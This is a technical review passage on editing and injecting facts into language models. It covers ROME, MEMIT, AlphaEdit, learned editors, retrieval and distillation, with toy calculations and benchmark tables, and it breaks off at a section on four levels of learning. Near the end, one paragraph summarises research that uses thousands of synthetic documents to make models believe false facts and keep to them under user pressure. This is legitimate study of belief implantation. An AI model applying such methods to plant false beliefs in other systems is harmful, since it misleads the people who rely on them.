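Meng and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 of their CounterFact swaps, making one edit at a time. In the table, efficacy is the share of edits after which the network gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Generalization is the same measure on reworded prompts. Locality is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

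| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| MEND | 99% | 65% | 38% |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100% | 97% | 6% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

### Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change

Fine-tuning needs only the prompt and the new answer. Every edit succeeded in GPT-2 XL, but locality fell from 78 to 40 percent. In GPT-J it fell to 10 percent, meaning that the network gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for about nine in ten prompts about neighbouring subjects.

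The constrained fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues minimizes the same loss but limits how far any single weight may move:

minimize −log P(a | q) subject to |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here *a* is the new answer, *q* is the prompt, θᵢ and θ′ᵢ are the *i*th weight before and after the edit, and ε is the limit. Locality recovers to 70 percent, but generalization drops to 49 percent, so the network has often learned little more than how to complete one sentence. In an example from Meng and colleagues, an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Afterwards, GPT-2 XL placed Curie in medicine or physics depending on the prompt's wording, and described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a biologist.

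The limit controls the size of the change but not its direction, and the direction determines which other inputs the change affects. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a table of weights *W* is δkᵀ, where *k* is the list of numbers that enters the table and δ measures how the loss responds to changes in the table's output. A training step of size η adds −ηδkᵀ to *W*. This shifts the output for any other input *k′* by −η(kᵀk′)δ. The number kᵀk′, which is the sum of the products of the two inputs' matching entries, measures how much the inputs overlap. If the inputs for Curie and Millikan overlap a lot, a step that changes the output for one also changes the output for the other.

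### Learned editors

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to improve the gradient before applying it. It computes the ordinary gradient for the request, and a small second network then alters its two parts, *k* and δ. MEND builds the weight change from the altered parts. This saves a great deal of computation because, in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL, the two parts have 8,000 numbers between them for each token, while the full table of weights has about ten million.

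The second network learns from practice edits. Its training rewards updates that also produce the new answer for rewordings and penalizes updates that change unrelated outputs. The results depend on the practice material. Meng and colleagues found that MEND generalized only moderately in its standard form, which practises on ordinary text. When they trained it on CounterFact, generalization rose to 97 percent but locality fell to 6 percent. Training on zsRE, the older question-answering set, gave 99 percent on rewordings with no visible damage. But zsRE tests for damage on a randomly chosen fact rather than on neighbouring facts, so it can easily miss such damage.

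MEND also breaks down with many edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that after 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the network gave the requested answer in 19 percent of cases, down from 26 percent before any edit. This is probably because the editor was trained on far smaller changes to the original network, so its updates don't suit a network that has changed a lot.

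### Writing a fact directly into a layer

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) together with CounterFact. ROME replaces most of the training with a formula, and much later work builds on it.

A transformer language model keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token in its input. In each layer, the attention block adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and the feed-forward block adds the result of processing each token separately. The feed-forward block has two tables of weights. The first expands the hidden state into a longer list *k*, and the second, *W*, turns *k* into the block's output, *Wk*. ROME edits *W* in one layer.

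Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a store of keys and values, an idea from 1970s work on memory models. Each key *k* represents a subject, and the output *v* = *Wk* is a value that represents what the network retrieves about that subject. If the keys are the columns of a matrix *K* and the values are the columns of *V*, then *WK* ≈ *V*. All keys pass through the same weights instead of having separate slots as in a database, so changing the value for one key can change the values for others.

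ROME first computes the subject's key, *k\**. It runs the network on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts, then averages *k* at the name's last token. Averaging over these texts makes the key depend less on what precedes the name.

The next step is to find the new value, *v\**. ROME replaces the block's output at the end of the subject's name with a trial list of numbers *z* and adjusts *z* by gradient descent while all the weights stay fixed. It minimizes

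(1/N) Σⱼ −log P(o\* | xⱼ + p, z) + D(P(· | p′, z) ‖ P(· | p′))

In the first term, *o\** is the new answer, *p* is the edit prompt, the *xⱼ* are *N* random texts placed before it, and the *z* in the brackets means the network is run with the replaced output. This term is small when the network gives the new answer whichever text comes before the prompt. In the second term, *p′* is a prompt such as "Space Needle is a", and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predictions for that prompt differ from those of the unedited network. *v\** is the best *z* the search finds.

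The second term matters because the key contains little about the relation. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The Space Needle is in", the key doesn't depend on "is in", so it would be the same if the sentence went on to give the tower's height. The edit therefore changes the layer's output whenever this name appears. The new value has to supply the new city and preserve everything else about the tower, but the search uses only one short prompt to preserve those other facts.

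The last step inserts the pair into *W*. The derivation assumes that training left *W* as the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. ROME looks for a new table *W′* that fits the old pairs as closely as possible and satisfies W′k\* = v\* exactly. The solution to this constrained problem satisfies

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

where Λ is a column of unknown numbers. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and the requirement W′k\* = v\* then determines Λ. The resulting change, ΔW = W′ − W, is

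ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The column v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the output the edit requires and the layer's current output. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines which keys the change affects. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited layer maps k\* exactly to v\*. The full set of keys in K is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that appear when the network processes a sample of Wikipedia.

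For any other key *k*, the layer's output moves by a share *s* of the same gap:

s(k) = (kᵀC⁻¹k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The share is 1 if *k* receives the whole change and 0 if its output stays the same. Ideally, the share would be near 1 for rewordings and near 0 for other subjects.

### A layer small enough to check by hand

Take a layer whose keys have two numbers and whose output has a score for Paris and a score for Rome. Let *C* be the identity matrix, *I*, so that C⁻¹ drops out of the formula, and let the weights be

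W = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. A key with positive numbers scores their sum for Paris and zero for Rome, so the layer sends every such key to Paris. To rewrite the key (1, 0) to Rome, set v\* = (0, 1). The present output is (1, 0), the gap is (−1, 1), and the formula gives

W′ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The edited key now produces Rome. A neighbour at (0.6, 0.8) has a share of 0.6. Its scores change from 1.4 for Paris and 0 for Rome to 0.8 and 0.6, so it still produces Paris. A neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) has a share of 0.8, and its scores are now 0.6 for Paris and 0.8 for Rome. It now produces Rome too, although the edit was not meant to change it.

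If we add a third number to each key, set it to zero for all the existing subjects, and add a column of zeros to the original *W*, we can inject a new fact at (0, 0, 1) without changing the outputs for those subjects. Overwriting a fact there would be just as harmless. If the layer already mapped (0, 0, 1) to Paris, replacing Paris with Rome would also leave the other subjects unchanged, because the third number in their keys is zero. In the two-number case, the edit changed other subjects because their keys overlapped with the edited key.

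An injection can do damage in the same way. Suppose the new subject's key is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the layer should send it to Rome. The existing subject at (1, 0, 0) has a share of 0.6, so its scores change from 1 for Paris and 0 for Rome to 0.64 and 0.60. One more such edit could make Rome score higher than Paris. A name that is new to a network still gets a key, which probably resembles the keys of similar names, so the key may not point in an unused direction.

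A two-dimensional example also shows the role of *C*. Suppose the sample used to estimate it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the vulnerable neighbour, (0.8, 0.6), nine times. With this *C*, the same edit to (1, 0) gives the neighbour a share of only 0.19, so the neighbour still maps to Paris. The formula steers the change away from keys that are common in the sample, but the weight change must be about 43 percent larger to produce the same result at *k\**.

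### Keys in real networks

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of overlap in Llama 2. On a scale where the original key scores 1, rephrasing the subject's name generally lowered the overlap to less than 0.4, and placing 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9. Some unrelated keys also overlapped strongly with the edited one. The closest match for Michael Jordan was the end of a passage that mentions Kobe, presumably the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

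These overlaps predict how ROME fails, and tests on 400 facts confirmed the prediction. ROME succeeded on every original prompt but on only about 61 percent of prompts with a rephrased subject. For example, after an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica, the network may still place the "Republic of Slovenia" in Europe. CounterFact's rewordings don't test for this because they change the sentence around the subject but keep the subject's name the same.

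Yan and colleagues add a small trained module that moves the keys for different versions of a name closer to the edited key. For rephrasings not seen in training, the module raised ROME's success rate from 63 to 76 percent but lowered locality by 1.5 points. They also argue that an edit adds a new value without removing the old ones, which would help explain why the original answer can return.

ROME stores an association in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and a sentence that starts with Seattle and ends with the landmark need separate edits. When 15 volunteers compared text from ROME and constrained fine-tuning, they more often rated ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat more often rated the fine-tuned model's text as more fluent.

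### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one pair at a time. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. It puts the new keys into the columns of a table *K₁* and the new values into *V₁*, and it minimizes the total squared error on old and new pairs. The solution is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

The columns of *R* are the gaps for the individual edits. C₀, which corresponds to *C* in ROME, is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a weight λ. Meng and colleagues typically set λ to 15,000. In effect, λ is the number of old keys weighed against the new ones.

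*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as solutions to the same problem, except that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting the new value against preserving the old ones. In the two-number layer with C₀ = I, MEMIT moves the output for the key (1, 0) only halfway to the new value, so Paris and Rome tie at 0.5. If C₀ is a tenth as large, the output moves 91 percent of the way, and the outputs for neighbouring keys also change more.

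MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from the third to the eighth in GPT-J, to keep the change to any one layer small. It first finds the hidden state that the last of these layers should produce for each fact. Starting from the lowest layer, it adds one sixth of the difference between the current hidden state and this target. It then recalculates the difference, adds one fifth of it in the next layer, and so on.

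After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the requested answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70 percent, well ahead of both ROME and MEND. Meng and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's lead to applying its objective only once, to all the facts, whereas ROME made 10,000 separate changes, each on top of the last.

MEMIT also has problems with sequential edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to make up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, one at a time, and found that locality declined steadily. The model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but MEMIT's efficacy was lower.

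### Confining the change to unused directions

AlphaEdit aims to prevent this gradual damage. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the same observation as the toy case, that a change at right angles to the existing keys leaves them alone. They collect the keys *K₀* for 100,000 triples from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys do not use, which mathematicians call a null space. A projection matrix *P* removes every other direction from the weight change, so that

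(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

whatever Δ may be. The old keys then need no further protection in the formula, and the full change is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where *Kₚ* contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less. The identity matrix *I* keeps the change from growing too large. The projection depends only on the preserved keys, so AlphaEdit can compute it once and use it for every edit.

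In the earlier three-number layer, let the preserved keys be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a new subject at (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection keeps only the third direction. The new subject moves 39 percent of the way to its target and scores 0.37 for Paris and 0.39 for Rome, so the edit barely succeeds. The subject at (1, 0, 0) does not change, whereas ROME's formula removed nearly all of its lead.

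In the same calculation, a request to change the answer at (1, 0, 0) itself fails, because the projection removes the entire change. It blocks changes along a protected direction whether the fact stored there should be replaced or kept, so an overwrite depends on the part of the subject's key that lies outside the protected directions. Keys usually have such a part, because they are long and AlphaEdit does not protect every direction in use. A real network uses almost every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less as free. The eigenvalue measures how much the sampled keys use a direction. The guarantee is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys, and it doesn't cover keys outside the sample.

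Fang and colleagues tested it with 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on Llama 3, a model of eight billion weights.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| Fine-tuning | 83% | 68% | 47% |
| MEND | 63% | 61% | 45% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

The scores for ROME, MEND and MEMIT are probably closer to collapse than to partial success. Each score is based on which of two answers the network gives a higher probability, so a network that had lost the facts altogether would score about 50 percent in every column. AlphaEdit clearly does better, although locality still drops by more than 20 points. The size of its advantage depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 99 percent efficacy and 96 percent generalization after the same number of edits.

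Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, locate the problem in the additions themselves. A long series of added changes increases the overall size of the weight table and its condition number, the ratio of its strongest to its weakest response, and small differences in the input can then cause large differences in the output. Their method, MOSE, multiplies *W* by an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects the layer's outputs and so leaves both quantities unchanged. It chooses the *Q* that minimizes

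λ‖QWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖QWK₁ − V₁‖²

and this problem also has an exact solution. Xu and colleagues report 12 percent better performance than existing methods on sequential edits across three models, with about 96 percent of general abilities intact.

Multiplication also has a limitation, because *Q* acts on outputs and so can't separate two keys with the same output. In the toy layer, where all keys point to Paris, any *Q* that changed one key's output to Rome would change them all to Rome. Outputs vary much more in a real network, but two subjects with very similar values should still be hard to separate.

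### Where a fact seems to be stored and where an edit works

Researchers call ROME and MEMIT "locate-then-edit" methods because they first try to find where the network stores facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to do this. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved the hidden states. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27 to about 8 percent. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved state, or a few adjacent ones, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

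Restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, and most of that effect came from the feed-forward blocks. ROME also worked best, on average, when it edited the middle layers at that token. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that these layers store the facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that each edit replaced a true answer. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then made ROME edits at layers throughout the network. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

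Tracing is used to locate where a network stores a fact, but a strong tracing effect at a layer barely predicts whether an edit there will succeed. In GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

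Much of the 94.7 percent of variation explained probably comes from the last layer, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every other tested layer. This left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues obtained the same result with measures of generalization and locality, and with GPT-2 XL, zsRE, constrained fine-tuning and MEMIT. They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing still added at most about three percentage points to the explained variation, even when the task used the same noisy input as tracing.

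One hypothesis is that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Since each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. It would be surprising if many layers could store the same fact, because swapping a network's layers usually damages it badly.

This result removes one argument for the methods but doesn't invalidate their formula. ROME needs a key that distinguishes the subject and a layer whose output can still influence the answer, but that layer need not have stored the original fact. A developer can choose the layer by trying several and comparing the results. Tracing may still have helped to identify the last subject token as a good place to edit, since ROME works better there on average. In a survey of editing methods, Zhang and colleagues found that locating methods tend to identify areas related to the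 subject rather than the whole fact, which is consistent with ROME's key containing little information about the relation.

The result also weakens the common argument that a successful edit at some layer shows the layer held the fact, because an edit may succeed where the fact is not stored. A successful edit also does not show that the original association is gone, since it may remain in other layers.

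### Rewriting a rule in an image classifier

The same kind of update can change how an image classifier processes a concept across all its classes. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Bau and colleagues, who made an image generator replace domes with trees. In one test, Santurkar's team edited a classifier to help it recognize vehicles on snow-covered roads. They took a single photograph of a police van and made a second version with a snow texture covering the road. They used the network's response to the snowy road just before a chosen layer as the key, and its response to the ordinary road just after that layer as the value. They then changed the layer to map the key to the value, so that it would process snowy roads like ordinary ones.

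The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicles in snow, not only police vans, while fine-tuning on the same example did not. In a larger set of artificial tests, fine-tuning corrected errors in the class used for the edit but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. The edit generalized better because it never used a class label. It changed how the network handles snowy roads, whereas fine-tuning linked the example to "police van".

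Editing snow might also harm classes that depend on it, such as skis. On 246 test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 percent, a net loss of three images. This edit gives a new meaning to an intermediate pattern, and later layers still determine the class, whereas the moves of bird species and other concepts were made in the classifier's last layer.

### Keeping the new fact outside the weights

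Other methods avoid the overlap problem by leaving the original weights unchanged. SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2022, stores edits in a separate memory. A classifier predicts whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original network answers.

GRACE keeps a list of hidden states at one layer of the network, with a replacement and a radius for each. When a later input produces a hidden state within the radius of a listed one, GRACE substitutes the stored replacement. WISE copies some of the network's weights, trains the edits into the copy, and sends each input through either the original weights or the copy.

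All three depend on recognizing when an edit applies. If the test for relevance is too strict, reworded questions still get the original answer, which remains in the weights, and if it is too loose, other questions get the new answer too. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 zsRE edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and had another model grade its freely written answers. With GRACE, only 5.5 percent were correct, compared with 2.8 percent before any edit. Locality hardly changed, going from 38.6 to 37.9 percent, probably because the edits were almost never applied.

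The simplest outside memory is the prompt. In-context editing places the new fact before the question, for example "The Space Needle is in Paris. Where is the Space Needle?" The model then computes P(a | c + q) instead of P(a | q), where *c* is the added text, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer. Zheng and colleagues extended this in 2023 with worked examples, including some where the new fact changes the answer and some where it should not. The method needs no access to the weights, and removing the text undoes the edit completely.

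Putting edits in the prompt requires supplying the right text every time. A developer can include a few edits in every prompt, but if there are thousands, a search system has to select the relevant ones. Zhang and colleagues note that retrieved text often contains irrelevant material, which can lead the model to a wrong answer. The model may also answer from its weights instead of the stated fact, as GPT-4 did when it rejected a false edit.

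### A return to training

Most weight edits also did poorly on freely written answers. Li and colleagues found that AlphaEdit gave the new answer in 61 percent of cases after 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, but in none for a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. MEMIT scored below 1 percent on both. To address this, EtCon, short for "edit then consolidate", uses further training in two stages.

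The first stage is a restricted form of fine-tuning that changes only selected feed-forward layers. For each request, the model writes out its reasoning, and the method replaces the final answer with the new one and discards examples in which the reasoning contradicts it. The model then trains on the whole text. For each token, the procedure computes a ratio *r*, the token's present probability divided by its probability in a reference copy of the model, and minimizes

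−min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

averaged over all tokens. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end. Once *r* passes 1 + ε, raising the probability further brings no gain. Li and colleagues found that ε = 0.6 worked best. With that setting, a token that started at 10 percent gets no further push after it reaches 16 percent, until the method updates the reference copy. The older limit on individual weights restricts the change in the network's numbers, whereas this one restricts the change in its predictions.

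The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer scores higher for stating the correct fact, following the required format, ending cleanly, and agreeing with the model's reasoning. The model thus practises continuing from its own text, whereas ordinary fine-tuning always supplies the correct preceding words.

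On CounterFact with Llama 3, the first stage alone raised the share of correct answers only from 0.6 to 3.3 percent. With both stages, the share was 67.1 percent, and 53.4 percent on rewordings. Locality fell from 31.8 to 24.2 percent, so the method has side effects. For Qwen2.5, the share of correct answers was 59.6 percent.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, produces most of the improvement in score, but it depends on the edit that precedes it. On zsRE, reinforcement learning without a prior edit raised Llama 3's score only from 2.8 to 5.2 percent, presumably because the model almost never produced the new answer and so was rarely rewarded. After AlphaEdit, the same training raised the score from 18.7 to 50.4 percent. Reinforcement learning could not repair a network that the earlier edit had ruined. On another set of questions, AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5's score to zero, and it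 remained at zero after the second stage.

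## How a network is taught something new and how the learning is tested

Unlike an edit, an injection has no original answer to displace. Its main difficulty is making the new fact usable. A network that trains on one sentence about a new subject usually learns to complete that sentence, but often can't use the fact in any other way.

### Why one sentence is seldom enough

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small language models the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." A model with 410 million weights then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5 percent of the facts tested. It gave no correct answers when the prompt was written like a list item, "- Capital of X:", and training four times as long did not help.

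The weights nevertheless contained the facts. When Jang and colleagues rewrote the list prompt to end in "is", accuracy rose to 95 percent. Copying the hidden state just before the answer from a working prompt into the failing prompt raised accuracy to 96 percent.

A second model first practised on 1,000 other capitals in five forms, including questions and a dialogue. It then learned the new capitals from the same plain statements as the first model and answered the list prompt correctly for 97.7 percent of them. Practice on wrong capitals also helped (64 percent), so part of what the model learned was how to respond to the form. The benefit did not reach every form, and "X's capital is" still worked for only 17 percent. These models have at most 1.5 billion weights. Larger models have the same problem, though their gap may be narrower.

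Reciting a fact is also easier than applying it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". One test question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepts any answer that states the fact, while strict grading requires the correct conclusion that the vessel would melt. When the training repeated one sentence in two formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Most of the invented facts, like this one, contradict general knowledge, so the training had to work against a rule the model had already learned.

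### How many times and in how many forms

There is no fixed number of times a network must see a fact to learn it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the chance of correct recall rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of times the fact occurs in the training text, so going from 10 occurrences to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) likewise measures recall as a function of the number of encounters instead of looking for the moment when a model acquires a fact.

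The standard method of injection is continued pre-training, in which the model is trained further on next-token prediction, using documents that contain the new facts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) found this ineffective for a small collection of documents. It proposes generating a larger body of text from the collection and training on that instead. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same approach, with each generated text based on the source documents to keep it faithful to them.

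Rewordings are the simplest kind of extra text. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, trained three models on Wikipedia articles about recent events and found that accuracy rose steadily as they added up to ten paraphrases of each passage. But Xu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, found no benefit beyond four wordings. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues always presented each fact 20 times, whereas extra paraphrases in the earlier study also meant extra repetition.

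Rewriting a document as a different kind of text can teach a model more than paraphrasing it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The documents were all published after their models' training data ended. They then compared these versions with the original documents and with paraphrases, using equal amounts of text. The table gives multiple-choice scores for OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights, when training resumed under conditions close to its original pre-training.

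| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 41% |
| The document, repeated | 37% | 42% |
| The document and nine paraphrases | 38% | 42% |
| The document, paraphrases and new genres | 40% | 49% |
| New genres only | 42% | 51% |

The new genres contained the tested phrases less often than the documents did, so leaked answers don't explain the result. The advantage was small in a model of one billion weights and grew with model size. But even with the best training, the model got more than half of the factual questions wrong, and the model trained only on new genres was worse at completing near-verbatim sentences from the documents.

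How much a model retains also depends on the training task. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* reports that models retained 48 percent of the facts presented in question-answering and fill-in-the-blank tasks, but only 17 percent of the same facts when the task was translation. *Enhancing Knowledge Injection with Surrounding Backgrounds in Continual Training LLMs* argues that plain rewrites teach a model only which words occur together.

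*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) argues that rote learning is not wasted. In its method, a model first memorizes subject-object pairs linked by a meaningless token, and is then trained on a few of these pairs with a meaningful prompt. The model can then answer such prompts about the remaining pairs. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that practice with a form carries over to other facts, and the method may take less work than rewriting every fact many times.

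Synthetic-document fine-tuning, by contrast, uses a great deal of text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and commentary that treat a chosen fact as true. The main experiments use 10,000 documents for each fact, and the model being trained reads each document once. Under pressure from a user, models trained this way kept to the fact better than models that had it only in the prompt. In similar experiments, *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the documents worked better when they agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the source had little effect. Because these experiments use false facts, the training counts as an overwrite wherever the model already held the true one.

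### Practice with study tasks

If practice with other facts helps a model use new ones, a developer can provide the practice first. In *SELF-TUNING*, Zhang and colleagues do this in three stages. In their experiment with documents about people, the first stage uses 1,136 practice documents, questions about them, and study tasks that a program builds from each text. Some tasks include the text and ask for a title, the names it mentions, or whether a given sentence follows from it. Others withhold the text and ask the model to describe the subject, fill in a missing name, or finish a sentence.

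In the second stage, the model trains on 127 new documents while reviewing the practice questions. In the third, it trains on the new documents alone. The program never turns the new documents into questions or tasks, so the model has to learn their facts from the plain text.

The table gives results for the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on questions about the new people, with the model answering in its own words.

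| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Continued pre-training on the new documents | 6.3% |
| Practice and new documents, then practice questions | 6.9% |
| Practice documents and questions, then new documents | 14.0% |
| Self-Tuning | 37.3% |
| No training, but the document is in the prompt | 55.2% |

Practising on questions before reading the new documents worked twice as well as practising afterwards. Adding the study tasks more than doubled the score again. Scores on two benchmarks of older knowledge did not fall. A separate reasoning test is much less informative, because Self-Tuning's score of 44 percent was the best of any method but below the 66 percent that a model would have scored by always answering "yes".

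### Distilling a definition

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of the same model. The teacher is given a definition of the new subject and the student is not, so the student is trained to predict as if it had the definition.

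The method first samples five short continuations of the definition, either from the model itself or from a stronger one. For a continuation *c* of *n* tokens, in which the subject's name ends at token ℓ, the loss is

L = 1/(n − ℓ) × Σⱼ D(P_T(· | d, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁) ‖ P_S(· | c₁ … cⱼ₋₁)), for j = ℓ + 1, …, n

Here *d* is the definition, P_T and P_S are the predictions of the teacher and the student, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ROME also uses. The sum starts after the name because the words before it don't identify what the text is about, and training on them could change the student's predictions for unrelated text.

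Take a model from before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and the continuation "ChatGPT can respond to questions". Suppose that after "ChatGPT can", the teacher gives "respond" a probability of 0.6, "fly" 0.1 and all other words together 0.3. The student, without the definition, gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Treating the other words as one option, the divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.43

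Training lowers this number by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the definition makes no difference to a later word, both copies already predict that word equally well and the divergence for it is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning would still train on it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether a model could draw simple conclusions from a definition. For instance, given that *Dracula* is a drama horror television series, it should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared" rather than "athletic". The table gives accuracy for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

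| Method | Questions about the new subject | Questions about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5% | 28.8% |
| MEND | 41.8% | 34.4% |
| Distillation | 65.9% | 32.5% |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% |

Fine-tuning on the same continuations gave the same accuracy on the new subject, so the continuations seem to account for most of the gain. In GPT-Neo, distillation harmed performance on other subjects less than fine-tuning did. In GPT-2 XL, distillation did better than fine-tuning on the new subject but worse on the others. Distillation also worked with up to 150 subjects at once.

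Direct training did better than distillation in a more recent comparison. O'Neill and colleagues taught a Qwen3 model with four billion weights twenty facts, one after another, and then tested it on the first nineteen. After direct training on varied examples, the model answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. After distillation, it answered 13 percent correctly when the teacher had written the practice answers and 27 to 31 percent when the student had written them.

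### Retrieval as the alternative

Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the network's weights unchanged. A separate model turns each passage in a collection, and each question, into a list of numbers. The system picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and adds them to the prompt. A developer can add a fact just by adding a document to the collection.

Ovadia and colleagues used 910 multiple-choice questions to compare retrieval with continued training. The questions covered events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended.

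| Model | Unchanged | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Retrieval and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 50% | 59% | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 22% | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| Orca 2 7B | 46% | 51% | 57% | 88% | 83% |

Retrieval scored much higher than training, and combining the two scored slightly lower than retrieval alone. Plain training lowered Llama 2's score to below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But the questions suited retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each one from a single passage in the collection, and the system only had to find that passage. Questions that draw on many documents would be harder for retrieval. The best number of passages to retrieve also varied unpredictably between models and subjects. The test used 2023 models and a basic form of training, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

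A model's score with the text in the prompt is a useful benchmark for injection. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3 scored 4 percent without the fact in the prompt and 91 percent with it, under lenient grading. A method that writes the fact into the weights should bring the score close to 91 percent.

### Four levels of learning

A test of an edit can ask whether the new answer beats the original one. An injection offers no such contest, so its tests ask how much the model can do with the new material once the text is gone. DeepKnowledge, the benchmark from *Memorizing is Not Enough*, divides this into four levels:

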